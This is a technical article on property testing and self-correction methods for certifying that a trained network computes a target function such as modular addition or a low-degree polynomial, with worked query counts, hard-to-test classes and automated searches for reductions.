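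The proof also assumes that f stays the same during the test. That is true of a network with fixed weights on the tester's own machine, but the operator of a remote service could change its answers in response to the queries. Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024), in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, discuss an adversary who can erase or corrupt t values of f after each query. An adversary who has seen x and y can guess that x + y comes next, so a tester who checks only such triples needs on the order of t queries. Checking sums of more than two random inputs avoids this problem because there are too many possible sums for the adversary to erase or corrupt. For general groups, *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) gives a test that needs on the order of 1/ε + log t queries.

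### From some homomorphism to addition

A network that has learned to subtract passes every check, and so does one that always outputs 0. Every homomorphism from pairs (a, b) to numbers modulo p passes, and these are exactly the functions ua + vb. There are p² of them, or 12,769 for p = 113, and only the one with u = v = 1 is addition.

Two values identify a function of the form ua + vb, because it equals u at (1, 0) and v at (0, 1). *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) uses the same fact to test for one specific linear function of several variables. For addition, both values should be 1, which we know without a general reference for addition.

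Running the network on those two inputs and looking at the answers is not enough, though. Consider a network that subtracts everywhere except at (0, 1), where it gives 1. It answers both inputs correctly, and the linearity test will almost certainly miss its single deviation from subtraction. The tester should ask what the nearby homomorphism gives at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is a question for voting. For a random r, compute

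f((1, 0) + r) − f(r) and f((0, 1) + r) − f(r),

and reject unless both equal 1. With r = (60, 100), the subtracting network gives 72 on (60, 101) and 73 on (60, 100). The difference is −1, or 112 modulo 113, so it fails.

Warmbrand describes the same step as a neighbour test, which checks that f rises by the right amount when the input moves by one generator. The generators are a few elements, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose repeated sums produce the whole group.

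A complete test of the network for a 60-bit prime, with ε = 1% and 95% confidence, then has two stages:

1. Run 101 rounds of the linearity test, which takes 303 runs of the network. If f is more than 1% away from every function ua + vb, this stage rejects with probability at least 95%.
2. Take one vote at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), which takes four more runs. If f is within 1% of some ua + vb, each run disagrees with that function with probability at most 1%, so a vote at (1, 0) equals u with probability at least 98%. If u is not 1, the vote equals 1 with probability at most 2%. The same goes for v.

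A network more than 1% away from addition is either far from the whole class, in which case the first stage misses it with probability at most 5%, or close to the wrong member, in which case the second stage misses it with probability at most 2%. Each such network falls into only one of these cases, so the test misses it with probability at most 5%. Passing the 307-run test therefore certifies, at 95% confidence, that the network is within 1% of addition, and a network that computes addition exactly always passes. Comparing outputs with a reference would take 299 runs. At 99% confidence, the test takes 473 runs, with two votes at each of the two inputs, and the comparison takes 459.

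Testers for narrower classes follow the same pattern. *An Optimal Tester for k-Linear* (2020) gives a tester for functions that sum at most k of their input bits modulo 2. The tester first checks that f is close to a linear function, then uses votes to examine which bits that linear function depends on. The second step needs correct values at on the order of k log k inputs, so the first step must establish closeness to within about 1/(k log k) to make it likely that all the votes are correct.

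Sometimes the relation is enough to identify the intended function. Devadas and Rubinfeld test a program P that should multiply n-bit numbers by a known constant b. When the sum of two inputs x₁ and x₂ overflows n bits, the program should satisfy P(x₁) + P(x₂) = P(x) + b · 2ⁿ, where x = x₁ + x₂ − 2ⁿ. A program that multiplies by some other constant fails this check whenever the sum overflows, which is about half the time.

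### A procedure that is right on every input

The certificate still allows the network to be wrong on 1% of pairs, and the owner may care about those pairs. Voting can correct these errors as well as identify the function. To compute a + b, the owner draws a random pair r, runs the network on (a, b) + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. The owner repeats this several times and takes the most common result. This method, called self-correction, works at every input, even one where the network is always wrong.

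The network for p = 113 that errs on every doubling always gives a wrong answer for 50 + 50. Self-correction with r = (30, 71) instead runs the network on (80, 8) and (30, 71), gets 88 and 101, and returns 88 − 101, which is 100 modulo 113. The shifted pair is another doubling only if the two entries of r are equal, so each vote is right with probability at least 112/113.

If half the inputs in use are doublings, the uncorrected network is wrong about half the time. The corrected procedure has the same small bound on its chance of error for every input, including doublings, so it no longer matters how often each input occurs. Only the internal queries need to be uniform, and the procedure draws those itself.

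The number of votes needed depends on the certified distance. If the network differs from addition on at most 1% of inputs, each vote is right with probability at least 98%. The majority of three votes is then wrong at most 0.12% of the time. The majority of nine votes, which take 18 runs, is wrong less than once in a million times. Rubinfeld and Chronis assume only that the network is wrong on at most 1/8 of inputs, so each vote is right with probability at least 75%. Their general bound gives 191 votes for 99% confidence, but an exact binomial calculation shows that 19 are enough.

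The guarantee no longer holds at distance 1/4, where a vote may be right only half the time. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to a random 30% of the pairs and subtracts on all the others. On any input, about 49% of the votes combine two subtractions, while only about 9% combine two memorised answers. Self-correction would then return the result of subtraction on almost every pair, including the memorised ones. The owner should therefore run the two-stage test before relying on corrected answers. The 5% chance that this test passed a bad network still applies to every answer computed afterwards.

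The result also describes a new procedure rather than f. The network's table has as many wrong entries as before, and anyone who calls the network directly on those inputs will still get wrong outputs.

Modular addition only illustrates the method, because forming x + y and combining the outputs already requires addition modulo p. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld aimed at functions that are harder to compute than the operations in the relation, such as multiplication. Devadas and Rubinfeld note that their checks need only additions and shifts, which take time proportional to the number of digits, whereas no known algorithm multiplies that fast.

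Someone who can only add and subtract could therefore correct the answers of a network trained to multiply modulo p. In the method Warmbrand describes, the user splits x at random into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, runs the network on all four products of the parts, and adds the results. Each of the four pairs is uniform on its own, so if the network is wrong on at most 1/16 of the inputs, all four answers are right with probability at least 3/4. A majority vote over 19 repetitions, which takes 76 runs, again gives 99% confidence at every input.

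## When passing local checks implies closeness to the target

The linearity test depends on a theorem that any function failing few of the checks is close to a homomorphism. Other relations can define a function just as completely but have no such theorem, and for them a high pass rate is very little evidence that a model is close to the intended function.

Take the whole numbers modulo N, with N even, and let the intended function be the identity, g(x) = x. Two conditions define it:

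f(0) = 0, and f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1 for every x.

Starting from f(0) = 0, the step relation fixes f(1), then f(2), and so on up to f(N − 1). Only the identity satisfies both conditions. Now consider

f(x) = x for x below N/2, and f(x) = x + N/2 for all other x.

This function is wrong on half of its inputs, but within each half, adding 1 to the input still adds 1 to the output. The step relation fails only where the halves meet, going from N/2 − 1 to N/2 and from N − 1 back to 0. With N = 1,000,000, a random check fails with probability two in a million, so a tester needs about 1.5 million checks for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Each check runs f twice, so this takes about 3 million runs, while trying every input would take one million.

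### Exact and robust characterisations

A set of consistency relations is an exact characterisation of a class if the class consists of all the functions that satisfy every relation. A robust characterisation must also guarantee that a function satisfying most of the relations is close to the class. Rubinfeld and Sudan made this idea precise in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996). According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability*, Stanislaw Ulam asked a related question about homomorphisms in 1940, but his question concerned functions that satisfy the homomorphism equation everywhere up to a small error.

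Robustness means that a function at distance τ from the class violates at least a fraction min(cτ, q₀) of the relations, where the constants c and q₀ don't shrink as the domain grows. About ln(1/δ)/(cε) passing checks then give confidence 1 − δ that the function is within distance ε of the class, as long as cε is below q₀. The step relation has no such constants, because a function at distance 1/2 can violate as few as 2 of the N relations.

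The converse is easy to prove. If a random relation involves k inputs, each uniform on its own, then a function at distance τ from the class violates at most a fraction kτ of the relations. A high failure rate therefore always implies some distance from the class, but whether a low one implies closeness depends on the relation.

Testing whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) reveals the faulty identity almost immediately. Let u and v be the positions of x and y within their halves, counted from 0. The function f adds an extra N/2 to every input in the upper half.

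- If u + v is below N/2, the relation holds. With x and y both in the lower half, neither side has an extra N/2. With one of them in the upper half, x + y is there too, and each side has one. With both in the upper half, x + y is in the lower half, and the two extras on the left add up to N, which is 0 modulo N.
- If u + v is N/2 or more, x + y spills over into the opposite half from the one it would otherwise be in. The right-hand side gains or loses an extra N/2, the left-hand side doesn't change, and the relation fails.

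Two random positions spill over with probability 1/2 − 1/N, so the relation fails for almost half of all pairs. Five rounds, which require 15 runs of f, catch the fault about 97% of the time.

A relation can detect a region of errors only if it links inputs inside the region to inputs outside it. Each step relation links an input to its neighbour, so as few as two step relations can cross the border of a block of half a million inputs with wrong outputs. But the addition relation links inputs from all over the domain.

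Networks that add modulo p could have the same kind of fault. Addition modulo p is the only function that satisfies f(0, 0) = 0, f(a + 1, b) = f(a, b) + 1 and f(a, b + 1) = f(a, b) + 1 for all a and b. Suppose a network adds correctly when a + b is below p, but returns a result one too high whenever the sum wraps around. For p = 113, it is wrong on 6,328 of the 12,769 pairs but violates only 448 of the 25,538 step relations, or 1.8%. For the 60-bit prime, it is wrong on about half the pairs but violates only a few step relations in 10¹⁸. By the bound of Ben Or and colleagues, it fails at least 2/9 of the linearity checks, so 12 rounds of that test would catch it with 95% probability.

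### The low-degree test

Apart from the homomorphisms, low-degree polynomials are the best-known class with a robust characterisation. A polynomial modulo p is a sum of terms such as 4a²b, and its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, counting repeats. The term 4a²b has degree 3, and multiplication, g(a, b) = ab, has degree 2.

Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests*, presents a test based on the work of Rubinfeld and Sudan. It applies to functions of m variables modulo a prime p, for any degree limit d below p/2. One round goes as follows:

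1. Draw a starting point x and a step h, independently and uniformly. Each is a list of m numbers modulo p.
2. Run the model on the d + 2 evenly spaced points x, x + h, x + 2h, …, x + (d + 1)h.
3. Multiply the output at x + ih by (−1)^(i+1) · C(d + 1, i), for i from 0 to d + 1, and reject unless the products add up to 0 modulo p.

C(n, i) is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose i things from n. For d = 2 the equation is

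−f(x) + 3f(x + h) − 3f(x + 2h) + f(x + 3h) = 0.

These coefficients come from taking differences repeatedly. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 have differences 1, 3, 5, 7. A second round of differences gives 2, 2, 2, and a third gives 0, 0. Each round lowers the degree by one, so d + 1 rounds reduce a polynomial of degree d to zero. The equation expresses the result of those rounds in terms of the original values. Goldreich proves that a function satisfies the equation for every x and h exactly when its degree is at most d.

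For a network that multiplies modulo 113, take x = (5, 7) and h = (10, 20). The four points are (5, 7), (15, 27), (25, 47) and (35, 67), and the correct outputs are 35, 66, 45 and 85. The check gives −35 + 198 − 135 + 85 = 113, which is 0 modulo 113. The tester adds, subtracts and triples numbers but never computes a product of two inputs. If the network had answered 46 instead of 45 at the third point, the total would have been 110 and the check would have failed.

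Goldreich proves that a function at distance τ from every polynomial of degree at most d fails each check with probability at least

min(τ, 1/(d + 2)²) / 2.

For d = 2 and ε = 1%, this is 0.5%, so the test needs 598 rounds at 95% confidence, or 2,392 runs of the network. He adds that the bound is probably not tight. For d = 2, a counting argument gives a better one. If f is at distance τ from a polynomial of degree at most 2, exactly one of the four points hits an error with probability at least 4τ − 12τ², and a single error always breaks the equation. Suppose f fails fewer than 1/32 of its checks. By Goldreich's theorem, τ is then below 1/16. If τ were also above 1%, the 4τ − 12τ² bound would make the failure rate at least 3.88%, which contradicts the assumption that it is below 1/32. So every function more than 1% away from the class fails at least 1/32 of its checks, and 95 rounds (380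 runs) are enough for the same confidence.

Passing those rounds still only places the network near some polynomial of degree at most 2. Such a polynomial in a and b has six coefficients, and its values at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) determine all of them. For multiplication the values are 0 everywhere except at (1, 1), where it is 1. As with addition, the tester should get these values by self-correction instead of asking for them directly. The vote of a random step h on the value at x is

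3f(x + h) − 3f(x + 2h) + f(x + 3h),

which is right with probability at least 97% if the network is within 1% of the polynomial. Six votes take 18 runs. A complete test for multiplication therefore takes 398 runs without a reference, compared with 299 comparisons with one.

### Where the degree enters

Goldreich's proof uses the same voting argument as the linearity test, but it must also handle a new difficulty, which is showing that the votes of two random steps h₁ and h₂ on the same x usually agree. The proof arranges the points x + ih₁ + jh₂ in a grid, with i and j running from 1 to d + 1. Each row and column, extended to include the point where i or j is 0, is a set of evenly spaced points like those the test draws, so the check fails on it with probability q. If all 2(d + 1) of these checks pass, both votes equal the same weighted sum over the grid. The votes therefore agree with probability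 at least 1 − 2(d + 1)q. A later step combines d + 2 such votes, so the argument needs q below roughly 1/(d + 2)².

This limit becomes severe at higher degrees. For d = 20, the bound guarantees a failure rate of only 1/968 however far the function is from the class, so a tester would need 2,899 rounds to be 95% sure of catching a function at distance 30%. Friedl and Sudan changed the test to take the last point at a random position on the line instead of the next evenly spaced one. Goldreich reports that their version rejects with probability at least min(0.124, τ/2) when p is large enough compared with d. 23 rounds are then enough for the same function.

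The random step h is essential. In one variable, the equations with h fixed at 1 also exactly characterise the polynomials of degree at most d, but they are not robust. Goldreich shows this by joining two different polynomials, one on each half of the domain. When p is much larger than d, the resulting function is at distance almost 1/2 from every polynomial of degree at most d but fails at most 2(d + 1) of the p checks. The faulty identity is a function of this kind. Drawing h at random requires no extra queries.

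The test also needs a large p. For single-bit inputs and outputs, added modulo 2, a test by Alon and co-authors runs the model on up to 2^(d+1) points per check, or about two million for d = 20. They showed that exponential growth in d is unavoidable.

Many networks take bits as inputs but return other numbers. Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan (2017), in *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids*, studied polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1. They found a way to test whether a function is close to a low-degree polynomial of this kind, using a number of queries that depends on the degree but not on the number of variables. Over the real numbers, however, any method of self-correction needs more queries as the number of variables grows. An owner could therefore certify that a function with many variables is close to a low-degree polynomial and still have no way to correct its remaining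 errors with few queries.

### Classes that no small set of checks can test

For the identity, a better choice of relation solved the problem. Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005), in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, proved that for some classes no choice solves it. These classes contain strings of n bits, and each string can be read as the output table of a yes/no function with n possible inputs. A list of constraints defines each class exactly, and each constraint requires three particular bits to include an even number of 1s. A string outside the class breaks at least one constraint, and the three bits in that constraint are enough to prove that it doesn't belong.

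Those three bits are hard to find. Ben-Sasson and colleagues showed that a tester has to read a fixed fraction of the whole string, even if the string is far from the class and the tester may choose each query after seeing earlier answers and may err in both directions. Reading that much is infeasible for a table with 10³⁵ entries.

The difficult classes come from random systems of constraints. Each constraint involves a small fixed number of bits (a further step reduces this to three), each bit appears in a small fixed number of constraints, and the number of constraints is proportional to n. If a string breaks only one constraint, flipping a bit in that constraint repairs it but breaks the other constraints that contain the bit. Flipping more bits to repair those breaks others in turn. In a random system, satisfying every constraint usually requires changing a fixed fraction of the bits,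 so the string is far from the class even though it breaks only one constraint.

A tester can check sums of constraints as well as individual ones. A string that satisfies several constraints also satisfies their sum, and bits that appear in an even number of them cancel out. With enough cancellation, a sum that involves only a few bits could combine a large share of the system's constraints. Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved that every tester for such a class can be turned into one that checks only sums of constraints, with the same number of queries. They also proved that in their random systems, the sum of many constraints always involves many bits.

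Redundancy explains much of the difference from the linearity test. In the hard systems, no constraint follows from the others, so a string can violate one constraint and satisfy the rest. In the linearity test for p = 113, changing a single output of a correct adder violates about 38,000 equations. Ben-Sasson and colleagues credit Daniel Spielman with the earlier, informal suggestion that testing might require highly redundant constraints.

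Slightly simpler constraints are easier to test. If each constraint involves only two bits, on the order of √n queries are enough, as Ben-Sasson and colleagues report from earlier work. *Testing Properties of Constraint-Graphs* shows that if each bit appears at most twice in the formula that defines the class, the number of queries needed does not grow with n. It also shows that this guarantee fails if bits may appear three times.

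None of this affects comparisons with a reference, which don't depend on the relations that the target satisfies.

### Functions with robust relations

Kaufman and Sudan (2007) argue in *Algebraic Property Testing* that symmetry makes algebraic classes testable. A class of functions is affine-invariant if shifting a member's inputs, or replacing them with linear combinations of each other, always gives another member of the class. Low-degree polynomials have this symmetry. If every member satisfies a relation among its values at certain inputs, transforming those inputs in the same way gives another relation that every member satisfies, so a single relation generates the redundancy a test needs.

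Kaufman and Sudan proved that for affine-invariant classes that contain all sums and multiples of their members, a single relation on k inputs guarantees a test. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of variables, but the bound is k raised to a power that grows with the number of values each variable can take. The bound is useful when variables take two or three values, but it is too large to be useful for p = 113. When inputs and outputs are both numbers modulo a prime, the only such classes are polynomials up to some degree, so the theorem covers no new classes.

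A weaker symmetry, without the shifts, allows more varied classes. One of their examples, modulo 3, is the class of all polynomials in n variables whose terms each have odd degree or degree at most 10. The degree can be as high as 2n − 1, yet a tester can use the same number of queries for every n.

Kaufman and Sudan also list earlier tests for functions that satisfy functional equations. Rubinfeld studied which of these equations are robust, including addition formulas such as the one that gives tan(x + y) from tan x and tan y. Most of the other known examples are error-correcting codes.

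Tasks such as recognising animals in photographs or summarising documents offer nothing comparable. Adding two photographs pixel by pixel doesn't produce a photograph whose label follows from the labels of the original two. Mirroring a photograph of a cat should not change its label, but a relation of this type leaves far too many functions in the class.

Addition modulo 113 also satisfies f(a, b) = f(b, a), a relation with the same weakness. The relation is robust, because if it fails for a share ρ of all pairs, f can be made symmetric by changing one of the two outputs wherever f(a, b) and f(b, a) differ, so f is within ρ/2 of a symmetric function. However, the symmetric functions include multiplication, the larger of a and b, and every constant. Identifying addition among them would take 6,441 further values, about half the table, whereas identifying it among the homomorphisms takes two.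 A useful relation therefore has to be robust and also narrow the possible functions to a class small enough for a few values to identify the target.

### Searching for relations automatically

For decades, experts derived these relations by hand. Vainstein and Jones made an early attempt to automate part of this work in *Checking Computation of Numerical Functions by the Use of Functional Equations*, which describes an algorithm that computes the coefficients of polynomial relations for common numerical functions.

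*Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise et al., 2024) presents Bitween, a more general tool that searches for randomized self-reductions, which are formulas that recover f(x) from the values of f at random inputs related to x. The votes used in self-correction are formulas of this type. Bitween runs a program at random x and r, and at combinations such as x + r, x − r and x · r. It forms all products of these outputs up to degree 2 or 3, uses regression to find a combination that always equals zero, drops the terms that contribute little, and rounds the remaining coefficients to simple fractions. An algebra program then tries to prove the result.

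From 15 random samples, Bitween found what Erata and colleagues believe is the first known reduction for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a common component of neural networks:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

The ratio σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals eˣ, so the formula is the homomorphism rule e^(x+r) = eˣ · eʳ rewritten in terms of σ.

Their benchmark has 80 functions, from x² and the logarithm to neural network activation functions. In the 2026 version, they compared several search methods and also let a language model propose new combinations of inputs, either alone or with Bitween's regression and algebra tools. The best results with a language model came from Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model released in 2025.

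| Method | Functions with at least one reduction | Proposed relations that failed verification | Average time per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming (GPLearn) | 32% | 54 | 140 s |
| Symbolic regression (PySR) | 38% | 60 | 335 s |
| Integer programming | 51% | 29 | 11 s |
| Linear regression | 54% | 46 | 5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.1 alone | 64% | 172 | 286 s |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with Bitween's tools | 80% | 26 | 378 s |

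Linear regression found reductions for 43 functions and the model with tools for 64. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did slightly worse with tools, covering 59% of the functions compared with 62% alone. Many of the new relations use inputs outside the standard list. For example, f(x) = e^(x²) satisfies f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)). On a separate set of 17 functions on matrices, quaternions and similar objects, the best model with tools found reductions for all 17 and linear regression for 11. Erata and colleagues caution that a failed search doesn't prove that no reduction exists, since they limited the degree and there are infinitely many possible inputs.

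A verified reduction is not enough for a test. The algebra program proves that the intended function satisfies the relation, but not that other functions violate it, let alone that the relation is robust. For example, a function that always returns 1/2 satisfies the sigmoid relation everywhere, and so does σ(kx) for any fixed k. A tester would therefore need at least one more value to identify σ itself.

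Some of the relations found also resemble the step relation for the identity. One relation for the sigmoid gives f(x + log k) from f(x) alone. With k fixed, each check compares only inputs a set distance apart, so a function that is wrong over a long stretch will rarely fail. Even for relations with a random r, the search drew x and r from −10 to 10, so x + r is not uniform over that range, which the voting argument requires it to be.

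The choice of benchmark limits the results in a more basic way. The algebra program needs a formula for the intended function, and anyone with that formula can usually write a reference implementation. For a task known only through labelled examples, Bitween could still run its regression on a trained network's outputs, but it would learn which relations the network satisfies, including any that result from the network's errors.

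## Random examples, chosen queries and the input distribution

The linearity and low-degree tests need chosen inputs because a log of random calls rarely contains x, y and x + y together. A log of m uniformly random calls contains about m²/2 pairs, and each pair's sum is also in the log with probability about m/N, where N is the number of possible inputs. The first such triple should therefore appear when m³ is about 2N, which takes around 30 calls for p = 113, about 870 billion for the 60-bit network, and about 10¹⁰⁰ for a function of 1,000 bits.

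*On Sample-Based Testers* (Goldreich and Ron, 2015) shows that if a property can be tested with q queries, each uniformly distributed on its own, then it can also be tested from random examples alone. For a fixed ε, on the order of N^(1 − 1/q) examples are enough, where N is the size of the full table, because a sample that large is likely to contain all the queries for some complete runs of the original tester. Goldreich and Ron compare the number of examples with N, so they count any number that grows more slowly than N as progress. With q = 3, however, the bound for the 60-bit network is roughly 5 × 10²³ examples, which is more than any log contains.

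### Fitting a function to the log

For linear functions, there is a much cheaper way to use a log. A linear function on n bits adds up the bits in some fixed set of positions, modulo 2. Its values at n inputs determine it completely, provided that none of these inputs is a sum of others. Such a set of inputs is a basis, and every other input is a sum of some of its members. Arora and colleagues describe Goldreich and Ron's tester in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*:

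1. Collect random examples until the inputs include a basis.
2. Work out the one linear function h that matches f on the basis.
3. Compare f with h on fresh random examples, and reject at the first mismatch.

If f is linear, h equals f and every comparison passes. If f is ε-far from every linear function, it is ε-far from h, which is linear. Step 3 is then an ordinary comparison with a reference, except that the tester built the reference from the log.

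Testing linearity takes on the order of 1/ε chosen queries or n + 1/ε random examples. For n = 1,000 bits, ε = 1% and 95% confidence, the test takes 303 chosen queries or 1,311 random examples. The first 1,012 random examples include a basis more than 99.9% of the time, and the other 299 check the linear function that the basis determines. For a million bits, the test still takes 303 chosen queries but about a million random examples.

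However the log is analysed, testing for linearity from random inputs takes about n examples, where n is the number of input bits. Among 990 random inputs of 1,000 bits, there is a chance of over 99.9% that none is a sum of others. When none is, some linear function fits any 990 outputs. A log of 990 calls to a network that computes a random function therefore looks just like a log from a linear one, even though the random function almost certainly differs from every linear function on about half of all inputs.

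Errors also lower the pass rate more here than in the linearity test. A network at distance 0.1% from a linear function passes the 303-run test 74% of the time. With the log, the same network passes about 27% of the time, because all 1,000 basis outputs in the log must be right, which happens 37% of the time, and the 299 comparisons must then succeed as well.

The number of extra calls depends on how many coefficients are unknown, and modular addition has only two. From f(5, 7) = 12 and f(100, 20) = 7, the tester can solve for u and v modulo 113 and get u = v = 1. Two random examples nearly always determine u and v, so about 301 random calls certify that the 60-bit network is within 1% of addition. Choosing the inputs doesn't reduce the number of calls in this case. However, the tester has to solve equations modulo p and evaluate ua + vb, so it needs a way to compute every function in the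 class, while the linearity test needs only addition.

### Testing with fewer examples than learning

Finding h amounts to learning the function. Kearns and Ron (1998), in *Testing Problems with Sub-Learning Sample Complexity*, asked whether a tester can work with fewer random examples than a learner needs. Such a tester can't begin by fitting a function to the data, because with so few examples, some function in the class would fit them perfectly even if the labels were random.

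The first case is yes/no functions of one number between 0 and 1 that are constant on each of at most s intervals. The tester cuts the range into s/ε equal cells and looks for pairs of examples in the same cell. At most s cells contain a point where the function switches, so two examples from one cell have the same label with probability at least 1 − ε/2. But if a function f is ε-far from every function with s/ε intervals, this probability is below 1 − ε. The tester accepts if the observed share of these pairs with matching labels is at least 1 − 3ε/4.

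Testing needs fewer examples than learning because of the birthday paradox, the fact that two people in a group of 23 are about as likely as not to share a birthday. With s = 1,000,000 and ε = 10%, there are ten million cells. About 63,000 random examples produce some 200 pairs that share a cell, which is enough to distinguish a match rate of 95% from one of 90%. Learning the function takes on the order of a million examples, because each interval needs at least one. The number needed for testing grows with √s, and Kearns and Ron prove that it cannot grow more slowly.

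Passing this test means only that f is close to a function with at most ten million intervals, ten times the number being tested for. Goldreich and Ron report that Balcan and co-authors later eliminated this gap for interval functions.

Kearns and Ron extend the method to decision trees and "aligned voting networks", which are, or at least resemble, models that people train in practice. A decision tree compares one input coordinate with a threshold at each branching point and gives a label at each leaf. An aligned voting network is a restricted neural network in which each hidden unit compares one coordinate with a threshold and the output is the majority vote. The table gives Kearns and Ron's bounds for functions of two numbers under the uniform distribution, with s = 1,000 leaves or hidden units.

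| Test | Growth with s | The tester must reject f only if its distance exceeds | from every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, random examples | s^0.625 | 49.988% | tree with up to 107,000 leaves |
| Decision trees, chosen queries | none | 10% | tree with up to 400 million leaves |
| Aligned voting networks, random examples | s^0.5 | 50% minus about 10⁻²³ of a percentage point | such network with up to 3.4 billion hidden units |

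Either "always yes" or "always no" matches any yes/no function on at least half of inputs. A function that passes the first test could agree with its nearest tree on only 50.012% of inputs. Kearns and Ron acknowledge that any function noticeably biased towards one answer passes, and mention a modification that would prevent this. With chosen queries, the distance to the nearest tree becomes reasonable, but only because the comparison class grows to include trees with 400 million leaves.

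The multipliers in front of these growth rates are also very large. In the first row the multiplier is about a million, so the bound is smaller than s only for trees with more than roughly 10¹⁶ leaves. The multiplier grows faster than exponentially with the number of input coordinates. Kearns and Ron describe their results as far from practical and present the tests as interesting only when the number of coordinates is small and fixed.

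They also show that if m random examples are enough to distinguish a class from random labels, then roughly m² are enough to learn a predictor that beats guessing by a margin on the order of 1/m. Testing with random examples therefore needs at least about the square root of the number of examples needed for this very weak kind of learning. In any case, the classes are too broad for a certificate of correctness.

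### Inputs in use and inputs in the test

A tester who can choose inputs has a different difficulty, since the inputs needed to check a relation may never occur in use. Suppose the users of the 60-bit network only add numbers below one million. Their inputs are about 10¹² of the at least 3 × 10³⁵ possible pairs. A network that is wrong on all of their pairs and right on all others would pass the linearity test but be useless to these users.

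A distribution-free tester avoids this by using two sets of inputs. Shirley Halevy and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced the approach, which Arora and colleagues call "self-correct and test" in *Low Degree Testing over the Reals*. The tester first queries f at uniformly random inputs to establish that votes over its outputs recover some homomorphism φ. It then draws inputs z from the unknown distribution D and checks whether f(z) equals the value of φ(z) recovered by a vote.

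For the 60-bit network, with ε = 1% and 95% confidence, the stages are:

1. Run the two-stage test for addition described earlier, which takes 307 runs.
2. Draw 305 real inputs z. For each, draw a fresh uniform r and reject unless f(z) = f(z + r) − f(r). This takes 915 runs.

If the network is within 1% of addition on uniform inputs, each vote is right with probability at least 98%, whatever z is. If it is also wrong on more than 1% of real inputs, each comparison exposes an error with probability above 0.98%, and the chance that all 305 comparisons miss is less than 5%. The total is 1,222 runs, compared with 299 if the owner can check real inputs against a reference. Faults that affect more of the real inputs take far fewer comparisons to find. For example, when half the real inputs are doublings, the network that errs on every doubling fails about half the comparisons.

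This works only for classes whose members can be self-corrected. A function of n bits is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers its output, and a loan model that should never penalise extra income has to satisfy a similar condition. A monotone function's values at random inputs rarely determine its value at a given input. Testing monotonicity under the uniform distribution takes a number of queries polynomial in n. *Distribution-Free Testing Lower Bounds for Basic Boolean Functions* (2009) cites Halevy and Kushilevitz's result that the number grows exponentially in n under an unknown distribution. For low-degree polynomials over bits, the number doesn't depend on n.

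### Rejecting a network that works in use

The two-set approach can also reject a network that would satisfy its users. Suppose users add only numbers below one million, and a network trained on those numbers adds them perfectly but gives nonsense on larger ones. Its distance from addition on the inputs users send is zero, yet it will fail the first stage. The definition of a tester permits this rejection because f is not a homomorphism on the whole domain, but the rejection does not show that the network makes errors in use.

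Kopparty and Saraf, in *Tolerant Linearity Testing and Locally Testable Codes*, object to off-distribution queries. They give the example of a program that runs quickly on typical inputs but may be very slow on others. It is reasonable to ask how close the program is to linear on typical inputs, but less reasonable to assume that the tester can run it on other inputs.

Their alternative makes every query look like a real input. A vote on z needs f at the uniform points z + r and r. They replace each of these with k inputs that add up to it, each of which follows D on its own. If y₁, …, y_k add up to z + r and w₁, …, w_k add up to r, then a linear f satisfies

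f(z) = f(y₁) + … + f(y_k) − f(w₁) − … − f(w_k).

A network that is right on nearly all real inputs passes nearly all such checks if k is small. Kopparty and Saraf combine this check with a similar one and prove that the failure rate bounds the distance under D from above and below.

The method works only if a few real inputs can add up to a uniformly distributed value. Suppose each bit of a real input is 1 with probability 10%, independently of the others. The sum of 20 such bits modulo 2 is 1 with probability 49.4%, which is nearly uniform, and Kopparty and Saraf show how to make the sums exactly uniform by correlating the draws. The method is much harder to use when the inputs are numbers below one million, because more than 500 billion of them must be added before the total can reach a 60-bit p. The tester also has to know more about D than samples reveal, whereas the two-set approach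 needs only the samples.

### Linear functions and polynomials of real numbers

For real-valued inputs, Fleming and Yoshida build the corrected function from the scaled Gaussian votes described earlier. Their test first checks three relations on Gaussian inputs, such as f(x − y) = f(x) − f(y). It then compares f with the corrected function at inputs drawn from D. The test makes on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) queries, regardless of the number of coordinates, n. Any tester that uses only random examples, even Gaussian ones, needs on the order of n examples.

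The logarithm came from repeating the votes at each real input until the corrected values were almost certainly all right. Arora and colleagues noticed that one vote per input is enough. If f is linear, every vote agrees with it. If f is far from linear, the tester needs only one correct vote at one input where f is wrong, and mistaken votes elsewhere do no harm. For ε = 1%, the comparison then takes 400 real inputs and 1,200 runs. With the constants in the proof, the first stage takes about 230 rounds of up to ten runs each. The two stages together take up to about 3,500 runs for a success probability of 2/3, regardless of how many coordinates the function has.

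Arora and colleagues extended the method to polynomials of degree d. Close to the origin, a vote on the value at z is the weighted sum of f at z + q, z + 2q, …, z + (d + 1)q for a Gaussian step q, with the same coefficients as in the low-degree test. For an input further out, the tester takes votes at d + 1 points on the line from the origin to that input, all inside a tiny ball around the origin. It then fits a one-variable polynomial to those values and extrapolates to the input. Each real input therefore takes (d + 1)² + 1 runs. With the one-vote improvement, the tester needs on the order of d⁵ + d²/ε runs in total, where the d⁵ term comes from the first stage.

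For d = 2, the ball has a radius of about 0.00002, while a typical Gaussian input with 1,000 coordinates lies about 32 from the origin. Extrapolating that far causes no problem in exact arithmetic, but it magnifies a rounding error more than a trillion times.

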